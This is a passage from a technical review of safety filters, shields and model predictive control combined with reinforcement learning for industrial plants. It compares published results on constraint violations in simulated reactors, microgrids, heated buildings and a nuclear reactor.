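The resemblance weakens the argument that learned controllers need no optimiser at run time. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy from the state the proposed action would lead to. If the backup keeps the plant within its limits in the simulation, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

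The four approaches divide the work differently between design and operation:

| Check | Prepared in advance | Done at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | game solved on an abstract model | look up the allowed actions |
| Reachability filter | safe set computed over the whole state space | look up the value of the next state |
| Barrier-function filter | one function b | solve a one-step optimisation |
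| Predictive filter | a small terminal set | plan over the whole horizon |

### A stirred reactor with a known safe set

Most work on safety filters comes from robotics. An exception is *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023), which uses a simulated stirred tank with a heat-releasing reaction. The controller sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K and must keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K.

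Bo and colleagues first computed the largest safe set, also called the maximum control invariant set. It covers the whole permitted temperature range but only part of the range of reactant concentrations. Outside this set, the reactor may be at an acceptable temperature and still be certain to break a limit later, whatever the coolant does.

They used this set in training by starting every run inside it and penalising any step that left it. This reduced failures but came nowhere near guaranteeing that the policies would stay inside the set. The 20 trained policies left it in an average of 8.42% of test runs, ranging from 0.02% for the best policy to 13.90% for the worst. Policies trained with the same amount of data but without the set failed in 34.30% of runs.

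The guarantee comes from a supervisor that predicts the next state before applying each action. If the predicted state is outside the safe set, the supervisor immediately retrains the policy and has it choose another action. If the policy has not produced a safe action after a fixed number of attempts, the supervisor uses one from a backup table. A policy that had failed in 7.91% of runs on its own had no failures in 10,000 runs with the supervisor. The corrections also improved the policy, which afterwards failed in 0.02% of runs without the supervisor.

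When disturbances are present, the supervisor must search for the worst disturbance within a stated bound and reject the action if that disturbance could push the reactor out of its safe set. With this search, the reactor again stayed in the set in all 10,000 runs. Without it, the reactor left the set in 28 of them, each time after the model had predicted a safe state. The search took 0.2 seconds, well within the 6 seconds between control actions, but each round of retraining took about 2 seconds, so there was time for only two rounds.

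The supervisor does not steer the plant toward its most profitable safe point. The best steady state was at 354.98 K, almost at the upper limit, but the policies trained for profit settled far from it. That optimum assumes no disturbances, so any controller would have to stay some distance from the limit. The reward also penalized leaving the safe set, even though the supervisor already enforced the limit. Bo and colleagues attribute the policies' distance from the optimum to this penalty, which outweighed the gain from approaching the edge of the set.

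### Layered shields for a remote power system

Real installations have many limits on different pieces of equipment, and a single shield for all of them is hard to design and to read. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several shields. The team includes engineers from the research institute of the Canadian power utility Hydro-Québec. Their microgrid supplies an isolated village from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators.

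Each device has its own shield. The battery's shield keeps its charge between 10% and 90%, with a small emergency reserve below that. Each generator's shield enforces a minimum run of 30 minutes, a three-minute warm-up, a five-minute cool-down and a cap on average power over 48 hours. A higher shield coordinates the two generators, and the top shield keeps supply equal to demand every minute. Each higher shield simulates the ones below it to predict which commands they will alter.

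The most elaborate check guards against generators that cannot start in time. A generator that has to cool down and warm up again can be unavailable for eight minutes. Before accepting a command to start or stop a generator, the top shield simulates the next nine minutes with the battery discharging at full power. The simulation assumes that demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates in the historical record. If the village would run short of power, the shield replaces the command with the nearest one from which the system can recover. The check does not use the demand and wind forecasts, so that a bad forecast cannot invalidate the guarantee.

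Over 100 simulated days based on real demand and wind data, the shielded policy broke no limits. It used 24% less fuel than the rule of thumb utilities now use, with similar battery wear. A policy trained with Lagrange multipliers also avoided violations when it ran without this recovery check, but it burned more fuel than the shielded one. Random commands passed through the shields stayed within the limits but performed poorly, so the shields alone did not produce good control.

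The test favoured the shields in one respect, because their internal simulators tracked the state of the simulated equipment exactly. Nekoei and colleagues consider this realistic for batteries, generators and turbines, which have precise sensors. The assumption would be harder to defend for a reactor whose catalyst is losing activity at an unknown rate. The shields' guarantee would also no longer hold if demand rose faster than it ever had before.

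### Filters learned without a model

Since a filter's model is often the hardest part to supply, some researchers try to learn the filter itself. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) start with a predictive filter for a linear plant. The filter solves a quadratic program whose inequalities normally come from the plant's equations. The researchers instead train the coefficients of those inequalities by reinforcement learning, with a fixed penalty for each violation and a smaller one for altering the proposed action. The filter thus learns the limit through a penalty, as a penalised policy does.

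In one test, on four connected water tanks with limits on their levels, a crude on-off controller broke the limits in 94% of steps by itself and in none with the learned filter. A conventional predictive filter also prevented every violation but needed about 120 times as many arithmetic operations per step. In a harder test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the conventional filter's optimiser found no solution at the highest noise level, while the learned filter had no violations. The conventional filter used a linear approximation of the cart, so its usual proof did not apply.

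Yin and colleagues also offer a certificate of persistent safety. It comes from a search over every state in a chosen safe set and every possible proposal, looking for the combination that would take the plant furthest outside. If even that combination leaves the plant inside, the filter is safe for any policy. The theorem has these conditions:

- The plant is linear, and the matrices that describe it appear in the search.
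- No disturbance acts on it.
- The filter solves its quadratic program exactly at every step, whereas the trained network runs a small fixed number of iterations, typically ten.

Certifying the filter requires a model, even though learning it does not. The search is also hard to solve exactly, so Yin and colleagues propose a relaxation that can confirm that a filter is safe but may be inconclusive. They report how often the filters broke limits in tests, but not whether any filter was certified, and they leave uncertain plants to future work.

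This certificate leaves out the disturbance, so a reactor filter that allows any move with T + u up to 100 °C would pass. Under the real disturbances, a policy that always outputs a heating move would then do no better with this filter than the MPC without a back-off, which broke the limit half the time.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a neural network to represent the safe set and then formally verifies the result. The verification uses a second network that approximates how the plant behaves under a fixed backup policy, so the proof applies to the real plant only if someone can bound the approximation error. The filter also relies on a model, using the plant's known equations to predict one step ahead.

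### When the model is wrong or the actuator is weak

Every guarantee so far depends on a model and usually on a bound for the disturbances. Suppose the reactor's disturbances reach 1.5 °C in either direction, while the filter assumes 1 °C. A policy that always pushes upwards keeps T + u at 99 °C, so the reactor exceeds 100 °C whenever the disturbance is above 1 °C, which happens in one minute in six. Even with the original disturbances, a thermometer that reads half a degree low would do as much harm as the steam leak did under MPC.

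The policy's own behaviour matters again when disturbances exceed the bound the filter assumes. A policy that targeted 98 °C without correction from the filter would never exceed 99.5 °C, even with the larger disturbances. The policy can therefore be as opaque as its designers like only if the filter's assumptions hold.

Engineers can protect against an uncertain bound by assuming a larger one. If they allow for 1.5 °C, the filter's threshold falls to 98.5 °C and the limit holds again, at a cost of 50 pence a minute. No guarantee is possible once the assumed disturbance exceeds the heater's cooling power of 2 °C a minute.

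The same thing happens if the cooling is weak. With cooling limited to 0.5 °C a minute and disturbances of up to 1 °C, a run of the worst disturbances raises the temperature by half a degree every minute, even at full cooling. Starting from 90 °C, the reactor passes its limit in the 21st minute. No starting temperature is safe forever, so the safe set is empty and no filter, MPC or trained policy can guarantee that the reactor stays within the limit. Such a run is very unlikely, and a controller could make violations rare by keeping the reactor cooler, but the plant would need a better cooling system to guarantee that they never happen.

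A working filter can still allow violations on real hardware when its model is wrong. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a barrier-function filter on a walking humanoid robot. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, the filtered robot had no violations. The real robot had 0.80 violations a second, down from 10.04 without the filter. They suspect that the filter's estimate of outside forces lagged when a foot hit the ground. Their theory predicts such violations. If the model error has a known bound, the theory guarantees only that the robot's joint speeds stay within a certain distance of the safe set, and that distance grows in proportion to the error. This weaker guarantee no longer holds if the filter's optimiser finds no solution.

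Defenders of run-time checks reply that some model is unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that if the safety of an action depends on the state of the plant, nobody can tell which actions are safe without at least a rough model of how the plant responds. MPC needs a more detailed model because it has to predict profit as well as safety. A filter's model can be crude as long as it errs towards caution. The water tank's model, for example, contains only ranges of flow.

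### Plants with many variables

Reachability methods calculate a value for every point on a grid covering the plant's states. With 50 points per variable, a grid for two variables has 2,500 points and a grid for ten has about 10^17. Bo and colleagues' reactor has two variables, but many industrial units have dozens, strongly connected to each other. Bo and colleagues doubt that reachability methods or barrier functions suit such units.

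Wang and colleagues recommend classical methods for plants with few variables and known equations, and learned certificates for plants with many variables. They suggest using reinforcement learning to estimate the safe set if engineers can run the plant only as a black box. But the learned set may be wrong, and engineers still need a model to verify it.

Engineers can also make the problem smaller. Any control invariant set can serve as the safe set, and a smaller one gives the same guarantee as the largest but leaves less room to operate. Predictive filters need only a small terminal set and compute the rest online. A shield only has to model what its rules depend on, so the computation doesn't grow with the rest of the plant. Shields seem the most promising option for process plants, where a few limits matter far more than the others. They are harder to use where units share steam, cooling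 water or recycled material, because a disturbance in one unit can then affect the critical variable in another.

### Cautious filters and policies that depend on them

A filter need not reduce performance, although many researchers expect it to because it blocks actions and interrupts learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the plant out of the largest safe set. To the learning algorithm, the filter is part of the plant. The filter leaves any policy that is already safe unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. Every filtered policy is safe, so none can outperform the best safe policy. An algorithm that finds the best policy for the filtered plant has therefore found the best safe one.

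The result holds only if a perfect filter exists and the same filter is used in training and operation. The reactor has a perfect filter, but most plants do not, for the reasons above. An imperfect filter blocks some safe actions, and the lost profit depends on how valuable those actions were. Plants tend to make the most money near their limits, so a filter that blocks safe actions near the edge of the safe set may be expensive.

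The theorem also doesn't cover what the policy would do without its filter. Suppose the reactor's policy trains behind its filter with earnings as the only reward. A policy that always outputs full heat then gets the same reward as one that aims for 99 °C, because the filter turns both outputs into the same action, so training doesn't favor the policy that aims for 99 °C. If someone later removes the filter, the full-heat policy heats the reactor from 99 °C to 150 °C in about 26 minutes.

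Alshiekh and colleagues accept this dependence and require the shield to stay on after training. Designers can discourage the dependence by penalising the policy whenever the shield corrects it, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions. In the microgrid, policies trained with a penalty also kept the generators running longer to avoid corrections, and the policy trained behind the shield without a penalty performed best.

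Adding the filter only after training causes a different problem. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such policies kept attempting unsafe actions, so the filter repeatedly overrode them and the system oscillated. Both problems are reasons to train and run the policy with the same filter, and to treat the two as one controller. An operator who has to bypass the filter for maintenance should also take the policy out of service.

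## Keeping MPC and learning only its parts

A predictive safety filter runs an MPC at every step only to correct a policy's proposed actions. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, consider it debatable whether this works better than training the MPC itself. Engineers who train the MPC let its optimiser choose every action within declared limits and use learning only to improve the other parts of the MPC.

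### The practitioners' case

Badgwell, who co-wrote the 2003 survey of industrial MPC, is sceptical that learned policies will take over. In *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak propose that an industrial controller must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. An offset-free controller leaves no lasting error between a measurement and its target, and a nominally stable one settles the plant when its model is exact. The list does not include limits by name, although flexibility presumably includes being able to change them.

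Badgwell and Bartusiak conclude that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks for the policy, is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They see more promise in using it to tune those controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage plant-wide disturbances such as changes in the weather.

Published comparisons give some support for keeping MPC. Reiter and colleagues list studies in which the model was known, and most of these found that MPC performed better than reinforcement learning. The margin was often small. It was less than 4% of cost in a power system and a thermal energy system, and 16% in a building. Some studies with poor models favoured reinforcement learning, but they did not test it against robust MPC.

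### What training can change

The effect of learning on a declared limit depends on which part of the controller training can adjust:

| Learned part | What training changes | Effect on a declared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weights | how much each error or move counts | none on a hard limit; a soft one may give way |
| Set-points | where the controller aims | none, but the plant may run closer to it |
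| Terminal value | the estimated cost beyond the prediction horizon | none within the horizon; may add a back-off |
| Model | the predicted response to each move | the same number now bounds a different prediction |
| Constraint functions | the limit, or the formula for the quantity it bounds | the limit itself moves |
| Recipe parameters | ramps, set-points and PID gains in a written procedure | no optimiser enforces it |

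In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a learned policy adjusts an MPC's tuning while the plant runs, and the MPC's model stays fixed. Changing cost weights can make a controller break soft limits, even though the weights look like the safest part to learn. Suppose the one-temperature reactor has a soft limit with a linear slack weight of 3 pounds per degree. If training raises the weight on earnings from 1 to 4, breaking the limit becomes worthwhile and the controller heats the vessel to 150 °C.

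Reiter and colleagues distinguish aligned learning from closed-loop learning. In aligned learning, each part has to match something real, so engineers can compare the model's predictions with plant data. In closed-loop learning, training adjusts the parts in whatever way improves the controller's total reward, even if the predictions get worse.

There is a theoretical reason to accept worse predictions. In *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, an MPC with a wrong model can still produce the best possible policy if its costs are changed in the right way. The right changes depend on the lowest achievable future cost from every state, which nobody knows in advance, so they use reinforcement learning to search for those changes.

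### How reinforcement learning adjusts an MPC

Brandner, Gros and Lucia (2025), in *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*, collect the adjustable numbers in a list θ, which can include parameters of the model, the costs and the constraint functions. Training repeats these steps:

1. At each state s, solve the MPC problem with the present θ and apply the first planned move, π(s).
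2. Calculate how much that move would change if each number in θ changed slightly. The equations that define the optimum reduce this to a linear system, so the optimiser does not have to solve the problem again for each number.
3. Estimate how much the total future reward, Q(s, a), would change if the move a were slightly larger.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 and average over the states visited. This gives the gradient, the direction in which θ should change:

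∇J(θ) = E[∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a)]

5. Change θ a little in that direction.

Many algorithms train neural network policies with the same formula. In those policies, θ contains thousands of network weights, whereas an MPC may have only a few adjustable parameters, most with a physical meaning.

Training can change the limit that the controller enforces, as the reactor example shows. Suppose the declared limit is 100 °C and training adjusts only a constant b in the model, which now predicts T + u + b. The reward is the usual earnings less 10 pounds per degree above 100 °C. With b at zero, the controller aims for exactly 100 °C and exceeds it half the time. Aiming higher would earn 1 pound per degree but add 5 pounds in expected penalties, so the reward would fall by 4 pounds per degree. Raising b lowers the heater move by the same amount, so the gradient for b is +4. With a step size of 0.1, b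 rises to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, and settles at 0.8.

The trained MPC still plans for 100 °C, but its model now predicts temperatures 0.8 °C too high, so the reactor averages 99.2 °C and exceeds its limit in 10% of minutes. A policy trained with the same penalty but no optimiser behaves identically. With a penalty of 1.5 pounds per degree, the model's bias b would settle at about −0.33 °C, and the reactor would be above 100 °C in 67% of minutes, even though every plan on the operator's screen would stop at 100 °C.

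### Tests on simulated reactors

Brandner and colleagues tested their method on a simulated stirred reactor with target temperatures of 126 °C in the vessel and 120 °C in its cooling jacket. Both temperatures had to stay between 80 and 140 °C. Random noise disturbed the plant, and two of its reaction coefficients varied by up to 5% at every step. In the simplest version, training could adjust only two coefficients of the MPC's model, not the limits.

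| Controller | Reward before training | After 5,000 episodes | After 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with two learned coefficients | −91.49 | −66.86 | −66.66 |
| Neural network | −506.41 | −192.80 | −167.90 |

The network never matched the performance of the untrained MPC. But the MPC had a large advantage, because it used the simulator's equations with errors only in their coefficients. The researchers also made the simulator differentiable, so the MPC's training could calculate step 3 directly, while the network's algorithm had to learn it from data. The gap would probably be smaller on a plant whose equations are poorly known.

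The MPC earned a higher reward than the network, but it kept to the limits less well in the run that Brandner and colleagues show. The network stayed within them by moving cautiously, while the MPC slightly exceeded the maximum concentration of one chemical, although by less than before training. The MPC's limits were soft, and the reward's penalty was low enough for a small violation to be worthwhile. Brandner and colleagues note that a larger penalty would reduce the violations, so the designer still has to choose how large to make it.

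Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni set up their MPC so that training can adjust almost every element, including the constraint functions. They tested it on another simulated reactor, with coefficients in the MPC's model deliberately wrong by 10 to 20%. Ordinary reinforcement learning took about 350 episodes of three minutes each, or 17.5 hours of operation, to approach the performance of an MPC with a perfect model. Adding Bayesian optimisation made learning much faster. This method fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next parameters to try.

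The paper describes the method as safe, partly because it discourages parameters that make the MPC's predicted cost rise during a run. The search weighs this stability test against other objectives. The test encourages good behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within its limits during the 600 training episodes.

### Learning the cost beyond the horizon

An MPC with a short horizon is quick to compute but does not account for the consequences of its moves beyond that horizon. Engineers can correct for this by adding a terminal value, an estimate of all the costs that follow the last predicted step. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions* (Li and Lee, 2026) describes a way to learn the terminal value.

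The researchers first run an ordinary MPC on a simulated plant with random disturbances and record the costs that follow each predicted state. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates these costs and the uncertainty of each estimate. The MPC adds the estimated cost plus three times the uncertainty to its objective, which discourages plans that end in unfamiliar states. The researchers run the new controller, keep it if it tracks the target better, and repeat.

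They tested this on a simulated reactor with an MPC that looked only three steps, or 54 seconds, ahead. After five to eight rounds, the squared tracking error was 77% to 86% lower than for the same MPC without a terminal value, with an average reduction of 80.52% over five sets of random disturbances. The gain is large, but the baseline is weak, since an engineer could also have improved it by lengthening the horizon. Controllers that ignored the uncertainty improved less steadily, but they also ran without the rule that rejects a worse controller, so the uncertainty term may not account for the whole difference.

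The test provides little evidence about limits, because the target for product concentration never exceeded 0.9 mol per litre and the maximum was 2.4. The optimiser enforced hard limits on predictions that assumed no further disturbances, as the one-temperature reactor's MPC does. Li and Lee also explain how to soften a limit, and warn that soft limits on such predictions do not guarantee that the disturbed plant will stay within the limits.

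With a softened limit, the learned value can supply some of the missing back-off, because the simulated costs include penalties for violations caused by the disturbances. In the one-temperature reactor, a one-step MPC with an accurate learned value and a penalty of 10 pounds per degree would aim for 99.2 °C, even though the declared limit is 100 °C. This back-off suits only the simulated disturbances. The Gaussian process measures uncertainty about the learned cost, and Li and Lee point out that this uncertainty does not include the difference between the simulator and the real plant.

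### What happens to the guarantee

If training cannot alter the constraint functions, an engineer can still read and change a declared limit afterward, which is an advantage over a policy network. But a guarantee also depends on the model and the back-off. Suppose the reactor starts with the correct model and a declared limit of 99 °C, which together keep it at or below 100 °C. If training changes b from zero to −0.5, the reactor can reach 100.5 °C, even though the declared limit is still 99 °C.

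Reiter and colleagues warn that in closed-loop learning "explainability, safety, generalization, and adaptability get lost", particularly if training can change the model or constraints. It seems wise to let training change only the costs and terminal value, and to have engineers check any change to the model as they would a new design. Restricting training this way loses some performance, since the whole improvement in Brandner and colleagues' simplest test came from correcting two model coefficients.

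Parameters that depend on the plant's state are harder to check. In *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026), a neural network sets the MPC's parameters for each state. If those parameters included a limit, engineers would have to examine the network to find out what values it could take.

Exploration during training can also break limits. Many algorithms add random noise to the move after the optimiser has chosen it, and in the reactor even half a degree of extra heating could take the temperature to 100.5 °C. Reiter and colleagues describe a safer method that adds a random term to the MPC's objective function. This varies the moves, but the optimiser still chooses only those that its model predicts will stay within the limits.

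### The cost of running and maintaining MPC

The main objection to keeping MPC is that it can require a lot of computation. A neural network produces an action in a short, predictable time. Reiter and colleagues point out that a nonlinear MPC often has no upper bound on its solving time, and its solver may fail to return a usable plan. MPC's model must also suit the optimiser, whereas a simulator for reinforcement learning can contain abrupt switches and other features that optimisers handle badly.

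A learned terminal value allows the MPC to use a shorter horizon. Engineers can also train a network to imitate the MPC and run only the network. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) addresses how to adjust such a network when the MPC's parameters change. The network runs quickly, but it has no optimiser to enforce the limits, so engineers have to bound its errors or add a filter.

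The objection about maintenance is weaker. MPC models deteriorate, but learned policies also go out of date. Reiter and colleagues note that a learned policy may need a whole new set of training data when the costs, the plant or the operating range changes. An MPC engineer can often update the model or edit the objective instead.

### Learning the numbers in a recipe

For some batch processes, a detailed model is too complex for any optimiser to solve in time, so plants follow written recipes. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* tested its method on a simulated polymerisation reactor whose recipe had three phases and 14 parameters, including feed ramps, temperature set-points and PID gains. A neural network chose each parameter when the recipe reached it, using the current state of the batch.

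Over 50 test batches, the learned recipes finished more than an hour faster on average than a manually tuned one and broke no limits. When reinforcement learning set the feed and the heating and cooling water temperatures directly, only 58 of the 288 trained controllers completed every batch. The best of them broke limits in 1.54% of the recorded states and was slower than the manual recipe. A nonlinear MPC with an exact model was the fastest.

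The recipe method relied only on a penalty in the reward to stay within its limits, so the absence of violations in testing doesn't guarantee that it will always do so. Even a controller that broke a limit in one batch in 20 would have about an 8% chance of completing 50 batches without a violation. The recipe method's advantage over a policy that sets every valve is that engineers can read the next phase's ramp and set-point before the phase begins, and can restrict each parameter to a range that experts have approved.

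## How often each design crosses its limits in tests

The recipe method and at least one other learned controller have never crossed their limits in tests. But most tests draw their disturbances from the simulator used to train the controller, and a real plant will eventually produce disturbances that the simulator did not.

### A reactor with a temperature band

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides an open-source set of simulated chemical processes for comparing learned policies with nonlinear MPC. Its test of limits uses a stirred reactor that must stay between 321 and 327 K. The controller sets the cooling water temperature to make a reactant's concentration follow a changing target. Each 25-minute run has 60 control steps, and the only uncertainty is measurement noise.

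One study compared two policies trained with the same algorithm. One was rewarded only for following the target, and the other was also penalized in proportion to the size of each limit violation. Over 50 runs, the violation rate was 7.27% without the penalty and 0.03% with it. The nonlinear model predictive controller (MPC) had no violations.

That MPC, which Bloor and colleagues call an oracle, is a benchmark, because no real controller could have all the information it uses: the simulator's own equations, the exact state of the reactor and the future value of every disturbance. It stayed within the limits, but that doesn't show that an MPC whose model engineers have fitted to plant data would do the same. The penalised policy followed the target less closely than the oracle, and Bloor and colleagues conclude that it was too cautious, but some of the difference must come from the oracle's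 perfect measurements.

The same caveat applies to the nonlinear MPC in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni set a harder test by giving their MPC a deliberately wrong model.

The experiment with limits covers only the stirred reactor, which was also an easy plant for learned policies. When the task was only to follow a target, three learning algorithms came within 0.016 of the oracle's normalised score on the reactor but fell 0.58 to 0.95 short on a system of four connected water tanks.

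### What a violation rate counts

Even the figure of 0.03% is hard to interpret, because Bloor and colleagues define their measure as the share of runs with at least one violation, and with 50 runs the smallest share above zero is 2%. One violation in the 3,000 steps across all runs would give about 0.03%, so the figures are probably shares of steps. If so, the policy without a penalty spent an average of 1.8 minutes of each 25-minute run outside the band, and it may have left the band in every run.

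Neither kind of share measures how far the plant went past its limit, or for how long. Suppose the one-temperature reactor could use either of two controllers. Controller A aims for 99.1 °C, so ordinary disturbances push the reactor slightly over its limit in 5% of minutes. Controller B aims for 99 °C, but once every 100 days a flaw in its policy heats the vessel to 150 °C before it cools again.

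| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minutes above 100 °C | 5% | 0.03% |
| Share of days with a violation | 100% | 1% |
| Excess, in degree-minutes per day | 3.6 | 12 |
| Usual length of a violation | 1 minute | 50 minutes |
| Highest temperature | 100.1 °C | 150 °C |

A trip limit of 110 °C would shut B down three or four times a year and never shut A down, even though B looks much better by either share. The excess in degree-minutes ranks the two correctly, but it is also an average, so a reactor that ran less than a hundredth of a degree too hot all day would have the same excess as B.

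### Penalties and multipliers in a heated house

Some of the most direct recent comparisons come from heating systems. A cold room is much less serious than an overheated reactor, but the control problem is similar because a building uses the least energy at the edge of its permitted temperature range.

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The controller adjusts the heat pump every 15 minutes and must keep the indoor temperature within a band that narrows when the family is at home. They trained each learned policy five times and ran all the controllers through the same three 14-day periods. They measured violations in kelvin-hours, so an hour at 2 K outside the band counts the same as two hours at 1 K outside it.

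The tests used two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Each was trained to stay within the band using a small fixed penalty, a large fixed penalty, or a Lagrange multiplier.

| Controller | Energy, kWh per m² | Violation, kelvin-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback loop | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, slack weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, exact penalty | 2.30 | 4.3 |
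| SAC, penalty 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, penalty 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC, multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, penalty 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, penalty 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG, multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |

No controller could avoid violations entirely, because a run can start outside the band and the house has no cooling.

Constrained training had no clear advantage over a large fixed penalty. The researchers set the violation budget to zero, which no policy could meet, so the multiplier rose in every run until it reached their cap of 100. From then on, it worked as a fixed penalty of 100. Policies trained with a penalty of 100 from the start had fewer violations under both algorithms, but used 2.5% more energy with DDPG and 10% more with SAC. Their violations also varied less between training runs, by about 8% of the average, compared with nearly 50% for the policies with multipliers.

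The MPC with an exact penalty had fewer violations than either policy with a multiplier, and used 17 to 18% less energy. Only SAC with the large penalty had fewer violations than this MPC, and it used 35% more energy. For every method, the last few violations took a lot of energy to avoid. At low weights, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of violation took at most 0.003 kWh per square metre. Changing the MPC from a slack weight of 2 to an exact penalty took 0.069 kWh per square metre for each kelvin-hour avoided.

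This was a fairer test of MPC than the one in *PC-Gym*, because the model was imperfect. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted it to two weeks of simulated operation, and over the next two weeks its predictions of the indoor temperature were typically off by 0.25 K. But MPC still had an advantage, because it received exact forecasts of the weather and of the heat from people and appliances, whereas the learned policies received fewer weather forecasts and no forecasts of that heat. When the researchers compared the whole range of weights, MPC did better in the two cold periods and SAC did better in the mildest one.

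### Adding a filter to the comparison

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares a penalty, a multiplier and a run-time filter in simulated commercial buildings from the Smart Buildings Challenge. In this competition, a single controller has to run buildings it has not run before. The filter uses a model of each room to keep the room within its comfort band.

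All three policies had the same network and the same amount of training. Chen and colleagues tested them for a week on each of four combinations of building and climate that they had kept out of training. They measured violations as comfort loss, an estimate of occupants' lost productivity, so a cold room doesn't count when it is empty. The total loss also includes energy and carbon emissions. The table gives both losses in thousandths, and lower is better.

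| Policy | Comfort loss after 50,000 steps | After 1.2 million | After 3 million | Total loss after 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 10.1 | 21.2 | 47.1 |
| Multiplier | 21.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Filter | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 57.2 |

The filtered policy kept the buildings comfortable from the first test on. Its energy use and emissions improved at first but worsened with more training. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause, but they suspect that the algorithm credits the action the policy proposed rather than the corrected action the building received.

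Compliance in training does not always carry over to tests. Between 1.2 million and 3 million steps, the comfort loss of the policy with a multiplier kept falling in training but nearly tripled in the held-out tests.

The policy trained with the fixed penalty never learned to keep the buildings comfortable, even though the penalty was large enough in theory. Chen and colleagues estimate that it was about four times the shadow price of comfort, so the best policy under this reward would have stayed within the band. The theorems on exact penalties describe that best policy but do not guarantee that training will find it. Chen and colleagues suspect that training failed because all the rooms shared one reward, which did not show which room had caused a violation.

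The multiplier may have outperformed the fixed penalty mostly because it was larger. It started equal to the fixed penalty and rose to between 50 and 61 times that value. Chen and colleagues did not try a fixed penalty that large, and the results from the Brussels house suggest that it might have worked as well.

They also entered an MPC that estimated each room's response from data while the building ran. It scored 0.012 on the competition's hidden test buildings (lower is again better). The learned policies scored 0.035 with the multiplier, 0.050 with the filter and 0.059 with the fixed penalty. These scores combine comfort with energy and emissions, so they do not show how often each controller left the band.

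### Disturbances that training left out

When the disturbances stay the same, the violation rate in testing can be close to the rate in training. In *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025), a learned MPC had a violation rate of 0.09% in training and 0.1% in evaluation.

Which policy performs better can change just outside the training range. Bloor and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG policies to hold a reactor at 340 K when its feed temperature jumped from 350 K to a value between 330 and 370 K. Within that range, the SAC policy did better because it responded more strongly. When the feed jumped to 375 K, only 5 K beyond the range, the SAC policy responded too strongly and caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature. The DDPG policy, which responded less strongly, did better. The experiment set a target for the reactor's temperature but no limit,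 so the results do not include a violation rate.

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, trained networks to imitate a nonlinear MPC for a simulated nuclear reactor, without reinforcement learning. The controller adds boron or water to the coolant as the reactor follows the demand for power. It must keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within 5% of a reference value. A 48-hour run passes only if the controller stays within this limit at every step.

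The tests ran the networks alone and with a run-time check. The check simulates the network's planned moves over the next 30 minutes and calls the MPC if the simulation breaks the limit. In the unfamiliar runs, the demand for power changed direction abruptly in ways that the training data did not contain. The ranges in the table cover four network designs, each trained 20 times.

| Controller | Familiar runs within the limit | Unfamiliar runs within the limit | Cost in unfamiliar runs, relative to MPC |
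|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 94–97% | 10–26% | 2.9–4.7 |
| Network with check | 99.8–99.9% | 98.5–98.7% | 1.14–1.26 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The MPC never crossed the limit because Beja-Battais and colleagues kept only the demand patterns that it could follow within the limit, 500 familiar and 175 unfamiliar. The networks kept to the limit in about 19 out of 20 familiar runs but failed to in most unfamiliar ones, which a test on familiar demand alone would not have revealed.

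The check prevented nearly all of these failures, although it called the MPC at only 3.1% of steps in the unfamiliar runs. The check depends on an accurate model, as Beja-Battais and colleagues note, and one is easy to obtain when the plant is simulated.

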